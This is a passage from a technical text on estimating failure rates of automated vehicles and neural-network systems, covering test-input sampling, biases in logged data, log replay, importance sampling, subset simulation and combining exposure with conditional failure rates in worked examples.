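*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of choosing which inputs to label. One method groups inputs by the model's confidence, giving 20% of the labels to the most confident 80% of inputs and 80% of the labels to the rest. The final estimate weights each group by its share of all inputs. For a model that recognises handwritten digits and fits its data well, the estimate's variance was 20% to 38% of the variance under random sampling.

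When they trained the same kind of model on partly wrong labels, the variance rose to around three times that of random sampling. This is about what we would expect if errors were equally common at every confidence level, because the variance relative to random sampling would then be 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4, or 3.25. The method concentrates labels where the model's confidence is low, but confidence predicts errors poorly when the model fits its environment badly, which is when an operator most needs the estimate.

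Li and colleagues' other method chooses a set of inputs that resembles the whole dataset in the activity it produces in the model's last internal layer. It needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. For models that predict steering angles from camera images, it needed 38% to 53% as many labels as random sampling in tests with partly blocked images or changed lighting.

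However, their estimate is a plain average over the selected inputs. It is unbiased only if those inputs represent the dataset, and there are no known selection probabilities to guarantee that they do. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) found that, for their least accurate model, the method's estimates began to drift from the true accuracy once they labelled 200 or more inputs.

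Guerriero and colleagues instead favour inputs that seem likely to cause errors. At each step, their method has an 80% chance of favouring these inputs and a 20% chance of picking at random, so every input can be chosen. They keep the estimate unbiased by dividing each error found by the probability of selecting that input.

One of their digit-recognition models was wrong on 95 of 10,000 images. With 200 labels, their method found about 45 of these errors on average, while random sampling found two. Its accuracy estimates were about as precise as those of the other methods. At a small sample size, 18 of 30 random samples contained no errors, giving an estimated accuracy of 100%. The extra errors also show operators which conditions to add to the next stress test.

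Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine this kind of targeted selection with cheap predictions from another model. Their estimate of the error rate is:

R̂ = (1/M) Σ V × [ℓ − λ(ℓ̃ − R̃)]

M is the number of labelled inputs, and ℓ is 1 if a human label shows that the tested model was wrong and 0 otherwise. ℓ̃ is the surrogate model's estimate of ℓ, and R̃ is the average of ℓ̃ over all inputs. The weight V corrects for some inputs being more likely than others to be selected.

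The term in brackets is the part of each error that the predictive model didn't predict. If the model is usually right, these remainders vary little, so a few labels give a precise estimate. If it is always wrong in the same way, subtracting R̃ removes that mistake.

The estimate is unbiased if the analyst fixes λ in advance. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest λ = 1 when the cheap model is strong and λ = 0.5 when it is weaker. Estimating λ from the same labels introduces a small bias that disappears as the number of labels grows. In tests on tabular and image data, their method gave more accurate estimates than earlier methods, and its intervals reached the intended coverage with fewer labels.

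No selection strategy is best for every system. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested 13 strategies on 17 models that classify computer code, and only some of the findings from image models held. Strategies based on the models' uncertainty were good at finding errors early, and those based on internal representations were more reliable for estimating accuracy, but results varied a lot between tasks. A city operator should try a method on a few hundred fully labelled crossings before relying on it.

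All of these methods estimate a rate for the records in the log. If foggy crossings are missing from the log, the estimate will be wrong even if it is precise.

### What the log leaves out

Full sensor data take up a lot of storage, so a car may save them only after a trigger such as hard braking or a human takeover. If fog is present at 1.1% of crossings, and the trigger fires at 10% of foggy crossings and 1% of clear ones, then fog will be present at 10% of the saved crossings, nine times its true share. Operators can avoid this bias by also saving a random sample of all crossings, such as one in a thousand, and estimating exposure only from that sample.

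If ordinary crossings never fire the trigger, no saved record represents them, so reweighting can't replace the random records. Rafe and Das show how strong a trigger's effect can be. Police officers mention a pregnancy in a crash report when it matters at the scene, for example when deciding whether to call an ambulance. The odds that a report mentioned a pregnancy were about 22 times higher if the driver was recorded as injured. In every year, the reports mentioned at most 3.1% of the pregnant drivers expected from birth statistics. Rafe and Das therefore call their result a count of documented cases and distinguish it from the number that occurred.

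Suspending service in bad weather lowers the exposure measured from the log. Suppose a fleet plans a million crossings in a year, cancels 8,000 because of fog and makes 3,000 in fog. The exposure calculated from completed crossings is 0.3% (3,000 of 992,000), but fog affected 1.1% of the planned crossings. The lower figure is right for estimating failures under the current policy, while the higher one is right for evaluating a plan to keep driving in fog or estimating how often passengers will be stranded. To calculate both, the operator needs to record the time, place and reason for every cancelled trip.

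The cancelled crossings were probably the foggiest, so the failure rate from the 3,000 crossings the fleet made may be too low for the cancelled ones. Weather records can show how foggy those crossings would have been, but not how often the system would have failed on them.

Avoiding difficult streets is harder to notice because the car still completes its trip and the log looks complete. If the routing software steers around a narrow street next to a school, the log contains few encounters with children there. The operator can compare how often the fleet drove each street with how often the shortest routes for the same trips would have used it. If the fleet rarely drives a street, the operator can weight the data from those few drives up to match demand. If the fleet never drives it, someone has to observe the street or send a car there with a safety driver.

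Some conditions stop the sensor from recording them. Thick spray may leave the camera with no usable image, or the fog detector may report nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar problem with an automatic checker for AI agents that handle transactions. On one batch of conversations that contained real errors, the checker flagged none. The correction formula then cannot determine the true share, because a flagged share of zero is consistent with many true shares.

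The remedy is to count missing data separately instead of treating it as clear weather. If 0.5% of crossings have no usable images and 0.3% of the others are foggy, the true share of foggy crossings lies between 0.3% and 0.8%, depending on how many of the missing crossings were foggy. An independent source, such as a roadside visibility meter, the wiper setting or another car nearby, can narrow that range. A second camera behind the same windscreen wouldn't help, because the same spray would block both.

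### Pavement photographs from surveyors and from citizens

Cities also receive records from residents, such as photographs of broken pavements sent through a reporting app. Lieu, Cadoni and colleagues (2026) suggest that vision-language models could help sort these reports. In *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?*, they tested four models on 514 photographs of pavements in Seoul where field teams had measured the width, slopes and surface condition.

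Lieu and colleagues took all their photographs with two types of phone, one metre above the ground and in line with the middle of the walking path. Residents photograph from whatever angle shows the problem, often at night or in the rain. The team states that its images don't represent citizen submissions, so the effect of this difference is still unmeasured.

It could be large, because the models performed poorly even on standardised pictures. Each model answered every question 30 times, and Lieu and colleagues used the spread of the answers to form a range that should have contained the true value 90% of the time but did so in only 17% to 47% of cases. Among the images with the most consistent answers, the range missed the measured value in up to 96% of cases. A city therefore can't identify the reliable assessments by checking whether a model gives the same answer each time.

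They then widened the ranges until they contained 90% of the measured values, a method called conformal prediction. This worked for all four models, but the best model's range for width still extended about one metre either side of its estimate. The Korean minimum is generally 2 m, so an estimate of 2.5 m, with a range of about 1.5 to 3.5 m, would not show whether the pavement complies. The 90% guarantee also holds only if new pictures resemble the ones used for calibration, and citizens' pictures may not.

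Selection bias in which pictures residents submit is a separate problem that better models wouldn't solve. Suppose 5% of pavement sections are badly damaged and residents are 20 times as likely to photograph a damaged section as a sound one. About half of the submitted pictures would then show damage. We can't estimate the citywide share from Lieu and colleagues' photographs either, because they come from four sites near facilities for older people, hospital patients, small children and blind people.

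A city needs two samples to use such a system. Inspectors should measure the pavement at a random sample of reported locations, which gives the model's error rate on real submissions. They should also visit a random sample of streets to find out how common damage is, including where nobody reports it.

### Published shares of rare events

Some operators publish datasets of rare situations, but these can't be used on their own to measure exposure. Waymo's 2025 dataset for end-to-end driving (software that goes straight from sensor data to a planned path) contains about 12 hours of driving in 4,021 segments, chosen for situations that Waymo says occur with a frequency below 0.03%. Because every published segment was chosen for its rarity, that figure has to come from the much larger body of driving that Waymo searched.

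To use a share like this, a city needs to know what it is a share of and how the operator found the events. If it were a share of driving time, 0.03% would be about one second per hour, while for junction crossings it would be up to 30 in every 100,000. An automatic search also misses some events, so its count is too low unless it is corrected using a labelled sample of the remaining driving. A city also can't tell from a combined figure for all rare situations how often a particular one occurs, such as a police officer directing traffic.

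### Replaying logs through a new model

When the software changes, the operator can use *log replay* instead of collecting all the data again. This means feeding the recorded sensor data to the new version and comparing its output with the old version's. Because the recorded conditions, such as the amount of fog, stay the same, replay can show how often the new version overlooks a pedestrian in conditions the fleet has already met.

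Two-phase sampling also works well here. The operator labels many of the cases where the versions disagree, because at least one version must be wrong. The operator also labels a smaller random sample of the cases where they agree, because both may have missed the same pedestrian.

The choice of recordings can make the new version look better than it is. If the car saved data only when the old version caused a takeover, every recording shows the old version failing, so the new version can only match it or do better on those recordings. Failures unique to the new version are most likely in crossings that the old version handled well and the car therefore never saved.

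Replay is nearly complete for a fixed camera that counts people, because the count doesn't affect where anyone walks. For a robotaxi, replay works only until the new version would act differently from the old one, which is also the limit of stress tests on recordings. If the new version braked at 2 m/s² where the old one kept its speed, the car would be 1 m behind its recorded position after one second, 4 m after two and 9 m after three. The recorded images would then show the street from a place the car hadn't reached.

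The other road users in the recording were also reacting to the old version of the robotaxi. A cyclist who waited because the robotaxi kept going might have set off if it had braked. The driver behind might have braked in time or hit it, but in the replay that driver continues as recorded, even through the place where the robotaxi would have stopped. Replay can therefore show that the new version would have braked, but testing whether braking would have prevented a crash requires simulated road users who respond to the car.

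## Estimating rare failures in simulated traffic

If a robotaxi crashes once in a million junction crossings, a road test will almost certainly not include a crash, and a year of logs may contain one or none. An analyst can use simulated traffic to estimate how often such rare failures occur if they can describe the surroundings as a probability distribution fitted to real data, such as the StreetWise counts of cut-ins. A computer draws a traffic situation from that distribution, lets the system drive through it and records whether the system fails. Simulated road users can react to what the system does, unlike those in a replayed log.

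The simplest estimate is the share of simulated runs that end in failure. Its relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(Np)), where p is the true failure probability and N is the number of runs (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025, *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*). Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about a million runs, nearly all of which end without a failure. Faster methods make dangerous situations more common in the simulation, then correct the estimate for that change.

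### Finding failures and estimating their probability

Many simulation studies search for failures without estimating how often they happen. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, who test collision avoidance on ships, distinguish three procedures:

| Procedure | What it looks for | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
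| Falsification | Any failure | An example of a failure |
| Most-likely failure analysis | The failure with the highest probability | The most plausible example |
| Failure probability estimation | The combined probability of all failures | A frequency |

Even the most likely failure can make up a small part of the total probability of failure. Suppose a system has one failure with a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others with a probability of one in 100 million each. The most likely failure then accounts for only about 1% of all failures.

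*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues at Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics applied it to the planning software of a commercial automated truck. They simulated another vehicle cutting in ahead of the truck on a highway. At each time step, a learning program added an error to the other vehicle's position as the truck perceived it. The program lost points for improbable errors. It also lost points when a run ended without a collision, and lost more the farther apart the vehicles had stayed. It therefore learned to cause collisions using errors that were as likely as possible.

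Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | About 3% |

The study finds failures but doesn't estimate their probability. The 94.6% measures how well the program had learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck would crash. The only information about frequency comes from the 2,000 ordinary runs, which produced no collisions. By the 3/n rule used for field samples, that result is compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.15% per cut-in under the simulated errors. This figure applies to one highway manoeuvre and can't be transferred to city junctions with pedestrians and cyclists.

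Adaptive stress testing also didn't reliably find the most likely failures. The errors behind its collisions had an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion method, so the diffusion method found far more plausible errors. Adaptive stress testing tends to settle on one pattern that causes failures and repeat it.

Warner and colleagues assumed that the error along the road had a standard deviation of 2 m at a distance of 50 m. They chose this as an upper limit that a sensor specification might allow, and argue that a sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. However, their probability model treats the error at each time step as independent, while real perception errors may persist for several steps. They found that a collision required a leftward bias in the errors, so a sensor with small but persistent errors could be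 more dangerous than the model implies.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of failure by running the simulation under a different distribution, q, in which dangerous situations are common. Each failure then gets a weight that corrects for the change:

P̂(failure) = (1/n) Σ 1[failure] × p(x)/q(x), with each situation x drawn from q

Here n is the number of runs, 1[failure] is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the simulation. The fog survey used the same principle when it oversampled riverside mornings and then weighted them by their true share of crossings.

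Suppose 300 of 1,000 simulated runs fail, and each failing situation is 10,000 times as common in the simulation as in real traffic. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001, and the estimate is:

300 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 0.00003

The system would fail in about 3 of every 100,000 real situations, not in 30% of them. The 95% interval is about 2.7 to 3.3 failures per 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 14 million runs to reach the same precision.

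The method works only if q includes every kind of failure that can happen under p. Suppose the simulation contains many dangerous cut-ins but no cars running red lights, and crashes with cars running red lights have a real probability of 0.00007. The true failure probability is then 0.0001, but the estimate remains 0.00003 with the same narrow interval. Kruse and colleagues warn that importance sampling can miss the less likely kinds of failure when a system has several.

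Drawing a tenth of the runs from p would give every failure some chance of being sampled, but the chance of seeing one of the red-light crashes in those 100 runs would be only 0.7%. A better safeguard is to search separately for different kinds of failure and make sure q covers all of them. Adaptive stress testing is well suited to this search.

A few very large weights can also make the estimate unreliable. Suppose one of the other 700 runs also fails, in a situation that q made only 11 times as common as in real traffic. Its weight is about 0.09, which raises the estimate from 0.00003 to 0.00012. That one run accounts for three quarters of the new estimate, so a repeat of the experiment without such a failure would give an estimate a quarter as large.

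The effective number of failures shows the problem:

effective number = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In this formula, w is the weight of each failing run. With 300 equal weights the result is 300, but adding the extra run lowers it to 1.8. An analyst should report this number next to the estimate, although it can't show that a kind of failure is missing entirely from the runs.

Weights often differ greatly between runs in traffic simulations because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for every decision the simulated drivers make. After 50 decisions, a ratio of 0.9 at each gives a weight of about 0.005, while a ratio of 0.8 gives 0.000014, which is smaller by a factor of about 360.

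*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits this by changing the behaviour of only one nearby vehicle at a time. For each vehicle, the method multiplies the probability of every possible action by the chance that the action leads to a crash, and adds up the products. It makes the vehicle with the highest total drive more aggressively and lets the rest drive normally, so their ratios stay at 1.

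### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* avoids these weights by splitting a rare failure into a series of more common steps. It needs a graded measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision during a run. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) describes the general algorithm, which requires no knowledge of how the tested system works internally. For a robotaxi, it would run as follows:

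1. Simulate 1,000 situations drawn from the real distribution and rank them by danger.
2. Keep the most dangerous 10% and note the threshold that separates them from the rest, for example a time to collision of three seconds.
3. Make small random changes to the situations kept, accepting or rejecting each change so that the new set follows the real distribution below the threshold.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new set until the threshold reaches the definition of failure.
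5. Multiply the shares from all the levels.

If the process takes four levels of 10% each, the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. This estimate takes about 4,000 runs. Ordinary simulation with the same number of runs would more likely than not produce no failures.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) uses a closely related method called adaptive multilevel splitting. The method's relative variance grows with log(1/p), where p is the probability of failure, whereas that of ordinary simulation grows with 1/p. If p falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, the relative variance roughly doubles with adaptive multilevel splitting but rises 10,000-fold with ordinary simulation.

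The method can still miss failures. Suppose a robotaxi overlooks only pedestrians in coats of one unusual colour. Few of the first 1,000 situations will include such a coat, and the time to collision does not show that changing a coat's colour would bring the system closer to failure. Norden and colleagues note that the kinds of failure found depend on the number of samples and on how wide a range of situations the random changes cover.

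### An early estimate for a driver-assistance system

Norden and colleagues used their method in what they describe as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system. They tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed on highways under a human driver's supervision. In each run, OpenPilot drove for up to ten seconds on a one-kilometre stretch of simulated highway with five other vehicles.

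In tests by Norden and colleagues, the driving system failed in roughly 1 in 10,000 simulations. The vehicles travelled at about 20 m/s, so a ten-second run covered about 200 m, and 10,000 runs covered about 2,000 km, or 1,250 miles. The team therefore reported one failure per 1,250 miles.

That number needs several qualifications, most of which they state themselves:

- A failure meant a time to collision below 0.1 seconds, which includes extremely close calls as well as crashes.
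- The simulator had no model of radar, although most cars with OpenPilot use radar to help detect other vehicles.
- The simulation left out the monitoring system that disengages OpenPilot when the driver stops watching the road.
- The estimate is biased if the simulated traffic, weather or images are unrealistic.

The estimate also had considerable sampling error. Norden and colleagues checked their method against about 160,000 ordinary simulations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, these would contain only about 16 failures, so the 95% interval for the reference rate extends about half its value in each direction.

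The weather had a larger, hidden effect. Many of the failures happened in heavy rain or with the sun shining directly into the camera, but Norden and colleagues chose the weather distribution instead of fitting it to records. Under their formula, it rained in about 42% of simulations. If rain fell during only 10% of real driving, the simulation would overstate rain's contribution by a factor of about four. Applying such a result to a city requires replacing the simulated weather distribution with measurements of how often vehicles there drive in each kind of weather.

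For events more common than about 1 in 1,000, ordinary simulation gave more precise results than multilevel splitting from the same number of runs. At the failure threshold, multilevel splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten. Adding an importance-sampling step, trained on the failures already found, reduced it about a hundredfold compared with ordinary simulation.

### A crash rate for simulated city streets

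More recently, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied urban driving in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, open-source self-driving software, in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The site includes a main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The software completed about 3,500 runs, each ending at a crash or after one full lap.

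Liu and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate a rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or about one every 330 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan was 3.00 × 10⁻⁶, or about one every 330,000 miles. Estimating a rate that low with a standard error of 10% would take more than 30 million miles of ordinary simulation, so importance sampling matters most for systems that drive well.

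In a separate test of 14 driving skills, the same study found that Autoware collided in 79% of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. Liu and colleagues chose more high-risk cases for that test to find out whether the software could handle them. Multiplying the 79% by the number of pedestrians who cross a city's streets away from crosswalks would therefore overestimate collisions, because most of these pedestrians step out at a safer distance.

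The simulation also revealed faults that nobody had looked for. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after replanning its path when another car edged in, but only if the two cars were in a specific position relative to each other. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. In other cases, Autoware took its right of way and hit drivers who had failed to yield. A city that cares about blocked junctions would need to count stuck vehicles separately from crashes.

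The estimate describes Autoware's decision-making in clear conditions, not its crash rate in a real city. Liu and colleagues bypassed perception and gave the software the true position of every object, so it could never overlook a pedestrian. They also tested it only in daytime, in sunny or cloudy weather. The estimate therefore contains no failures caused by fog, glare or a dirty lens.

*Perception error models* are one way to include those failures. They reproduce statistically how often and how badly a detector goes wrong in each situation, without simulating every camera image. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) used such a model with importance sampling to estimate rare failures of automated braking. An analyst studying a city could fit separate error models to detections in fog and in clear weather, then estimate a failure rate for each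 condition. Any error in the fit would carry over into the estimate.

### Dependence on the traffic model

An importance-sampling estimate is only as good as p, the model of real traffic. If the simulated drivers cut in half as often as real ones, a system that fails at cut-ins will seem safer than it is. More runs would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error. In *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) object to crash-rate estimates because these require complete and accurate data on driving behaviour, which are difficult and expensive to collect.

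Zhou and colleagues propose measuring the share of all possible situations that are dangerous for a vehicle, regardless of how likely each situation is. They argue that for highly automated vehicles, this measure ranks systems in roughly the same order as crash rates would. But a city can't use it to estimate how many crashes to expect. It also gives common and nearly impossible situations equal weight, just as average robustness scores do with perturbations, so the ranking may be unreliable when two systems fail in different situations.

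Developers of traffic models usually reply that they can check the model against real crash data. Liu and colleagues report 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile for simulated human drivers, about 2% below the real rate. This agreement is not strong confirmation, because they had adjusted the model to match crash statistics. Each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, and they repeatedly scaled the probabilities of such mistakes until the frequencies of different crash types resembled the real ones.

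The close match therefore shows that the adjustment worked, but it doesn't show that the model would predict crashes it hadn't been fitted to. A model can also produce the right number of crashes for the wrong reasons, for example with too many distracted drivers and too few speeding ones. That would distort the result for an automated car that handles distracted drivers much better than speeding ones. A stronger check would compare the simulation with data left out of the fitting, such as near misses or crashes in another city. Liu and colleagues had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

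Better models of driver behaviour may reduce the problem. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared crash rates from several behaviour models in a large simulation. Its proposed model gave a rate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, which did not differ significantly from the baseline. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) instead uses records of real crashes to guide simulated road users. It does this because existing simulations of dangerous traffic can misrepresent how people behave, how vehicles move and how often situations occur. This approach also depends on limited data, because crash records are sparse.

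Another reply is to treat the model's error as part of the uncertainty. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, warn that simulation may underestimate risk, and propose an upper limit with a separate term for each source of error:

failure rate ≤ estimate + sampling error + system-model error + environment-model error

The system-model error arises because the simulated car differs from the real one, for example in its brakes or sensors. The environment-model error arises because the simulated traffic and surroundings differ from real ones. In the worked example above, the estimate was 0.00003 and the sampling error about 0.000003. If the two model errors could be as large as 0.00001 and 0.00002, the upper limit would be 0.000063, about twice the estimate. Importance sampling and subset simulation reduce only the sampling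 error, which is the smallest of the three here. He and colleagues acknowledge that the two model errors are hard to calculate, so in practice someone often has to estimate them by judgment.

A simpler check is to repeat the estimate with other plausible traffic models. Importance sampling lets the analyst reuse the existing simulation runs, because p appears only in the weights. Suppose data from another part of the city suggest that the failing situations are twice as common as the first model assumed. Each weight then doubles to 0.0002, and the estimate doubles to 0.00006. Reusing the runs works as long as they cover the situations that are common under the new model. If plausible models give failure rates that differ by a factor of ten, the analyst should report that range along with the sampling interval.

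Practitioners share many of these concerns. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, worked with 21 practitioners at one large car company to assess recent research on testing automated driving. Five of the practitioners rated the importance and urgency of 12 open questions. The question of how to show that a simulation is credible and manage its differences from reality scored 4.20 out of 5. Only two questions scored higher, both about testing systems in which a single AI model turns sensor data into driving. These ratings come from very few people, but they suggest that faster algorithms alone won't solve the problem of estimating rare failures in simulation.

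The practitioners said their company already uses techniques such as subset simulation. They saw a key limitation in the number of variables needed to describe a traffic situation. Even the short highway scene that Norden and colleagues simulated took 426 numbers to describe, and a busy junction with pedestrians, cyclists and parked vehicles could take many more. The practitioners also doubted whether some generated scenarios were realistic, and preferred methods that learn from real driving data.

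Most of the research assessed wouldn't give a city a failure rate. All 16 studies on testing methods generate dangerous scenarios, but only one, on car-following, is described as estimating the probability of failure.

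## Combining test results and exposure into a deployment failure rate

An analyst calculates the deployment failure rate by multiplying each condition's exposure by its conditional failure rate and adding the products. The arithmetic is quick, but it is harder to decide how to handle conditions nobody tested, failure rates from artificial tests, and conditions that occur together.

### A worked example

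In a hypothetical example, a robotaxi operator uses the trip as its unit. It estimated the share of trips in each condition from a random sample of 2,000 trips. The failure rates for clear days and dry nights come from ordinary service, and those for rain and low sun come from simulated trips with artificial rain and glare.

| Condition | Share of trips | Failure rate | Contribution | Failures per 100,000 trips |
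|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.62 | 0.001 | 0.00062 | 62 |
| Dry night | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.00100 | 100 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00090 | 90 |
| Low sun | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00150 | 150 |
| Untested | 0.01 | Unknown | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 1,000 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00402 to 0.01402 | 402 to 1,402 |

A trip can start in sunshine and end in rain, so the operator needs a rule for assigning each trip to one row. Here, any trip with rain counts as rain, by day or night, and a dry trip with low sun at any point counts as low sun. The operator has to classify the test trips by the same rule.

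The tested conditions contribute 0.00402 to the failure rate, or 402 failures per 100,000 trips. Low sun causes 37% of these failures, although it affects only 3% of trips. The total ranges from 0.0040 if the car never fails in the untested 1% of trips to 0.0140 if it always does. This range has no most likely value, so its midpoint isn't a best estimate.

The full range is safer to report than a single estimate. Giving the untested trips the average failure rate of the tested ones puts the total at 0.0041, but this assumes the untested conditions are about as difficult as ordinary driving, and they may include flooded streets and police officers directing traffic.

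### The uncertainty of the total

The shares and failure rates are themselves estimates. Write p for a condition's share of trips and r for its failure rate. If the failure rates come from separate tests, the variance of the total is:

Var(total) = Σ pᵢ² Var(rᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢ rⱼ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) + Σ Var(pᵢ) Var(rᵢ)

The first term is the uncertainty from the failure rates, and the second is the uncertainty from the shares. The third is usually very small. The shares covary because they must add up to one, so a sample with too many rainy trips has too few trips of other kinds. For n independent trips, Var(pᵢ) = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, and the covariance of two different shares is −pᵢpⱼ/n.

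Suppose each failure rate in the example comes from 20 failures. The tested part of the total then has a standard error of 0.00050, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.0030 to 0.0050. The variance comes from these sources:

| Source of uncertainty | Data | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, clear day | 20 failures in 20,000 trips | 8% |
| Failure rate, dry night | 20 failures in 5,000 trips | 20% |
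| Failure rate, rain | 20 failures in 2,000 trips | 16% |
| Failure rate, low sun | 20 failures in 400 trips | 42% |
| Shares of trips | 2,000 sampled trips | 14% |
| Third term | | 1% |

The low-sun failure rate is the most useful one to measure more precisely. Another 400 test trips in low sun would reduce the standard error by 11%, while another 20,000 clear-day trips would reduce it by only 2%. Sampling another 2,000 trips to measure the share of trips in each condition would reduce it by 4%.

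If every test trip costs the same, the best number of trips for each condition is proportional to p × √(r(1 − r)). Low sun should then get about 3,500 of the 27,400 test trips in the table, rather than 400. This allocation would cut the variance from the failure rates by more than half without adding trips.

The untested row matters more than any of these because it makes the total uncertain by 0.01, five times the width of the sampling interval. If the operator could identify those conditions and complete 100 independent trips in them without a failure, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate there at 3% and on the row's contribution at 0.0003. The row's 1% share is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 trips in the sample. The true share could be about 1.5%, which would raise the upper limit of the total from 0.014 to 0.019.

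The ranking also depends on how the operator sampled the trips. If the trips all took place on a few days and the design effect is 5, the shares account for about 45% of the variance. Sampling more days then becomes worthwhile.

Zhao and colleagues use the same formula without covariances because they assume all the estimates are independent, which they acknowledge is hard to justify in practice. Here, omitting the covariances between the shares overstates the shares' part of the variance by only about 16%. The omission matters more when failure rates are similar across conditions. If the rates were all identical, errors in the shares would not affect the total, but the formula without covariances would still include some uncertainty from them.

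Leaving out covariances between failure rates is riskier. If the same simulator makes both rain and low sun too easy, both estimated failure rates will be too low, and the errors will add up instead of partly cancelling. If the errors in all four rates were perfectly correlated, the standard error from the failure rates would be 0.00089 instead of 0.00046.

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, also found that most of the uncertainty comes from the failure rates. They studied a simple model of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They used 63 hours of recorded driving to estimate how often three traffic situations occur, and simulated the controller's response with no human driver to intervene.

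| Situation | Encounters per hour | Crashes per encounter | Crashes per hour (standard error) | Share of variance mainly from the crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 0.0073 | 0.151 (0.033) | 93% |
| Another car cuts in | 4.71 | 0.0019 | 0.0089 (0.0066) | 97% |
| The car approaches a slower vehicle | 4.62 | 0.0092 | 0.043 (0.024) | 98% |

To separate the error caused by limited recordings from the error caused by limited simulations, de Gelder and Op den Camp repeatedly resampled the recorded situations, refitted their distribution and reweighted the existing simulation runs. For braking, the standard error from the limited recordings was 11 times as large as the one from the limited number of simulations, so running more simulations would hardly have helped. Crashes mostly happened in extreme situations, which were rare in the recordings. After about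 37 hours of data, a single case of a car approaching a much slower vehicle at about 100 km/h visibly raised the estimated risk.

For cut-ins, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors extends below zero, so the interval should come directly from the resampled results or from a logarithmic scale. The estimated crash probabilities also fell as the researchers added data, and they suggest that with little data, their method smooths the distribution too much and makes extreme situations look too common. The standard errors don't include that bias.

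The number of encounters also varied more from hour to hour than it would if the encounters were independent. *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021), which analyzed the same recordings earlier, rejected the Poisson distribution, the usual model for such counts, in all three situations. For braking, the Poisson distribution would give a standard error of 0.57 encounters per hour, but the variation between hours gives 1.2. An analyst using the Poisson formula would therefore report an interval about half as wide as it should be.

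### Correcting artificial failure rates

In the worked example, rain and low sun contribute 0.0024 of the estimated 0.00402, so 60% of the estimate depends on the transfer assumption. Testing that assumption for rain requires a sample of trips in natural rain that represents the city's mix of drizzle and downpours.

Suppose the car fails in 2% of trips in natural rain, compared with 1% in artificial rain. The correction is:

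0.09 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.0009

The tested part of the total rises from 0.0040 to 0.0049, and rain overtakes low sun as the largest source of failures.

The size of the natural sample limits how precise the correction can be. If the 2% comes from 10 failures in 500 trips, the 95% interval for the natural rate is about 1.0% to 3.7%. The interval for the tested part of the total then widens from about ±0.0010 to ±0.0014. The earlier interval was narrower because it didn't account for the possibility that artificial rain was easier to handle than natural rain.

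The failure rates in this sample, 20 in 2,000 artificial trips (1%) and 10 in 500 natural ones (2%), could reflect the same underlying rate. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2% would require about 2,300 trips of each kind. Driving the same routes in both conditions can reduce that number.

The natural rate is the better central estimate despite its wide interval, even if the difference between the two samples isn't statistically significant. Pooling them would give a rate of 30 in 2,500, or 1.2%, most of which would come from artificial trips. It would also assume that the artificial and natural rates are equal, which the comparison was meant to check.

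If no natural sample exists, the operator should label the result as conditional on the artificial test and show how it changes if the test is wrong. For low sun, the calculation looks like this:

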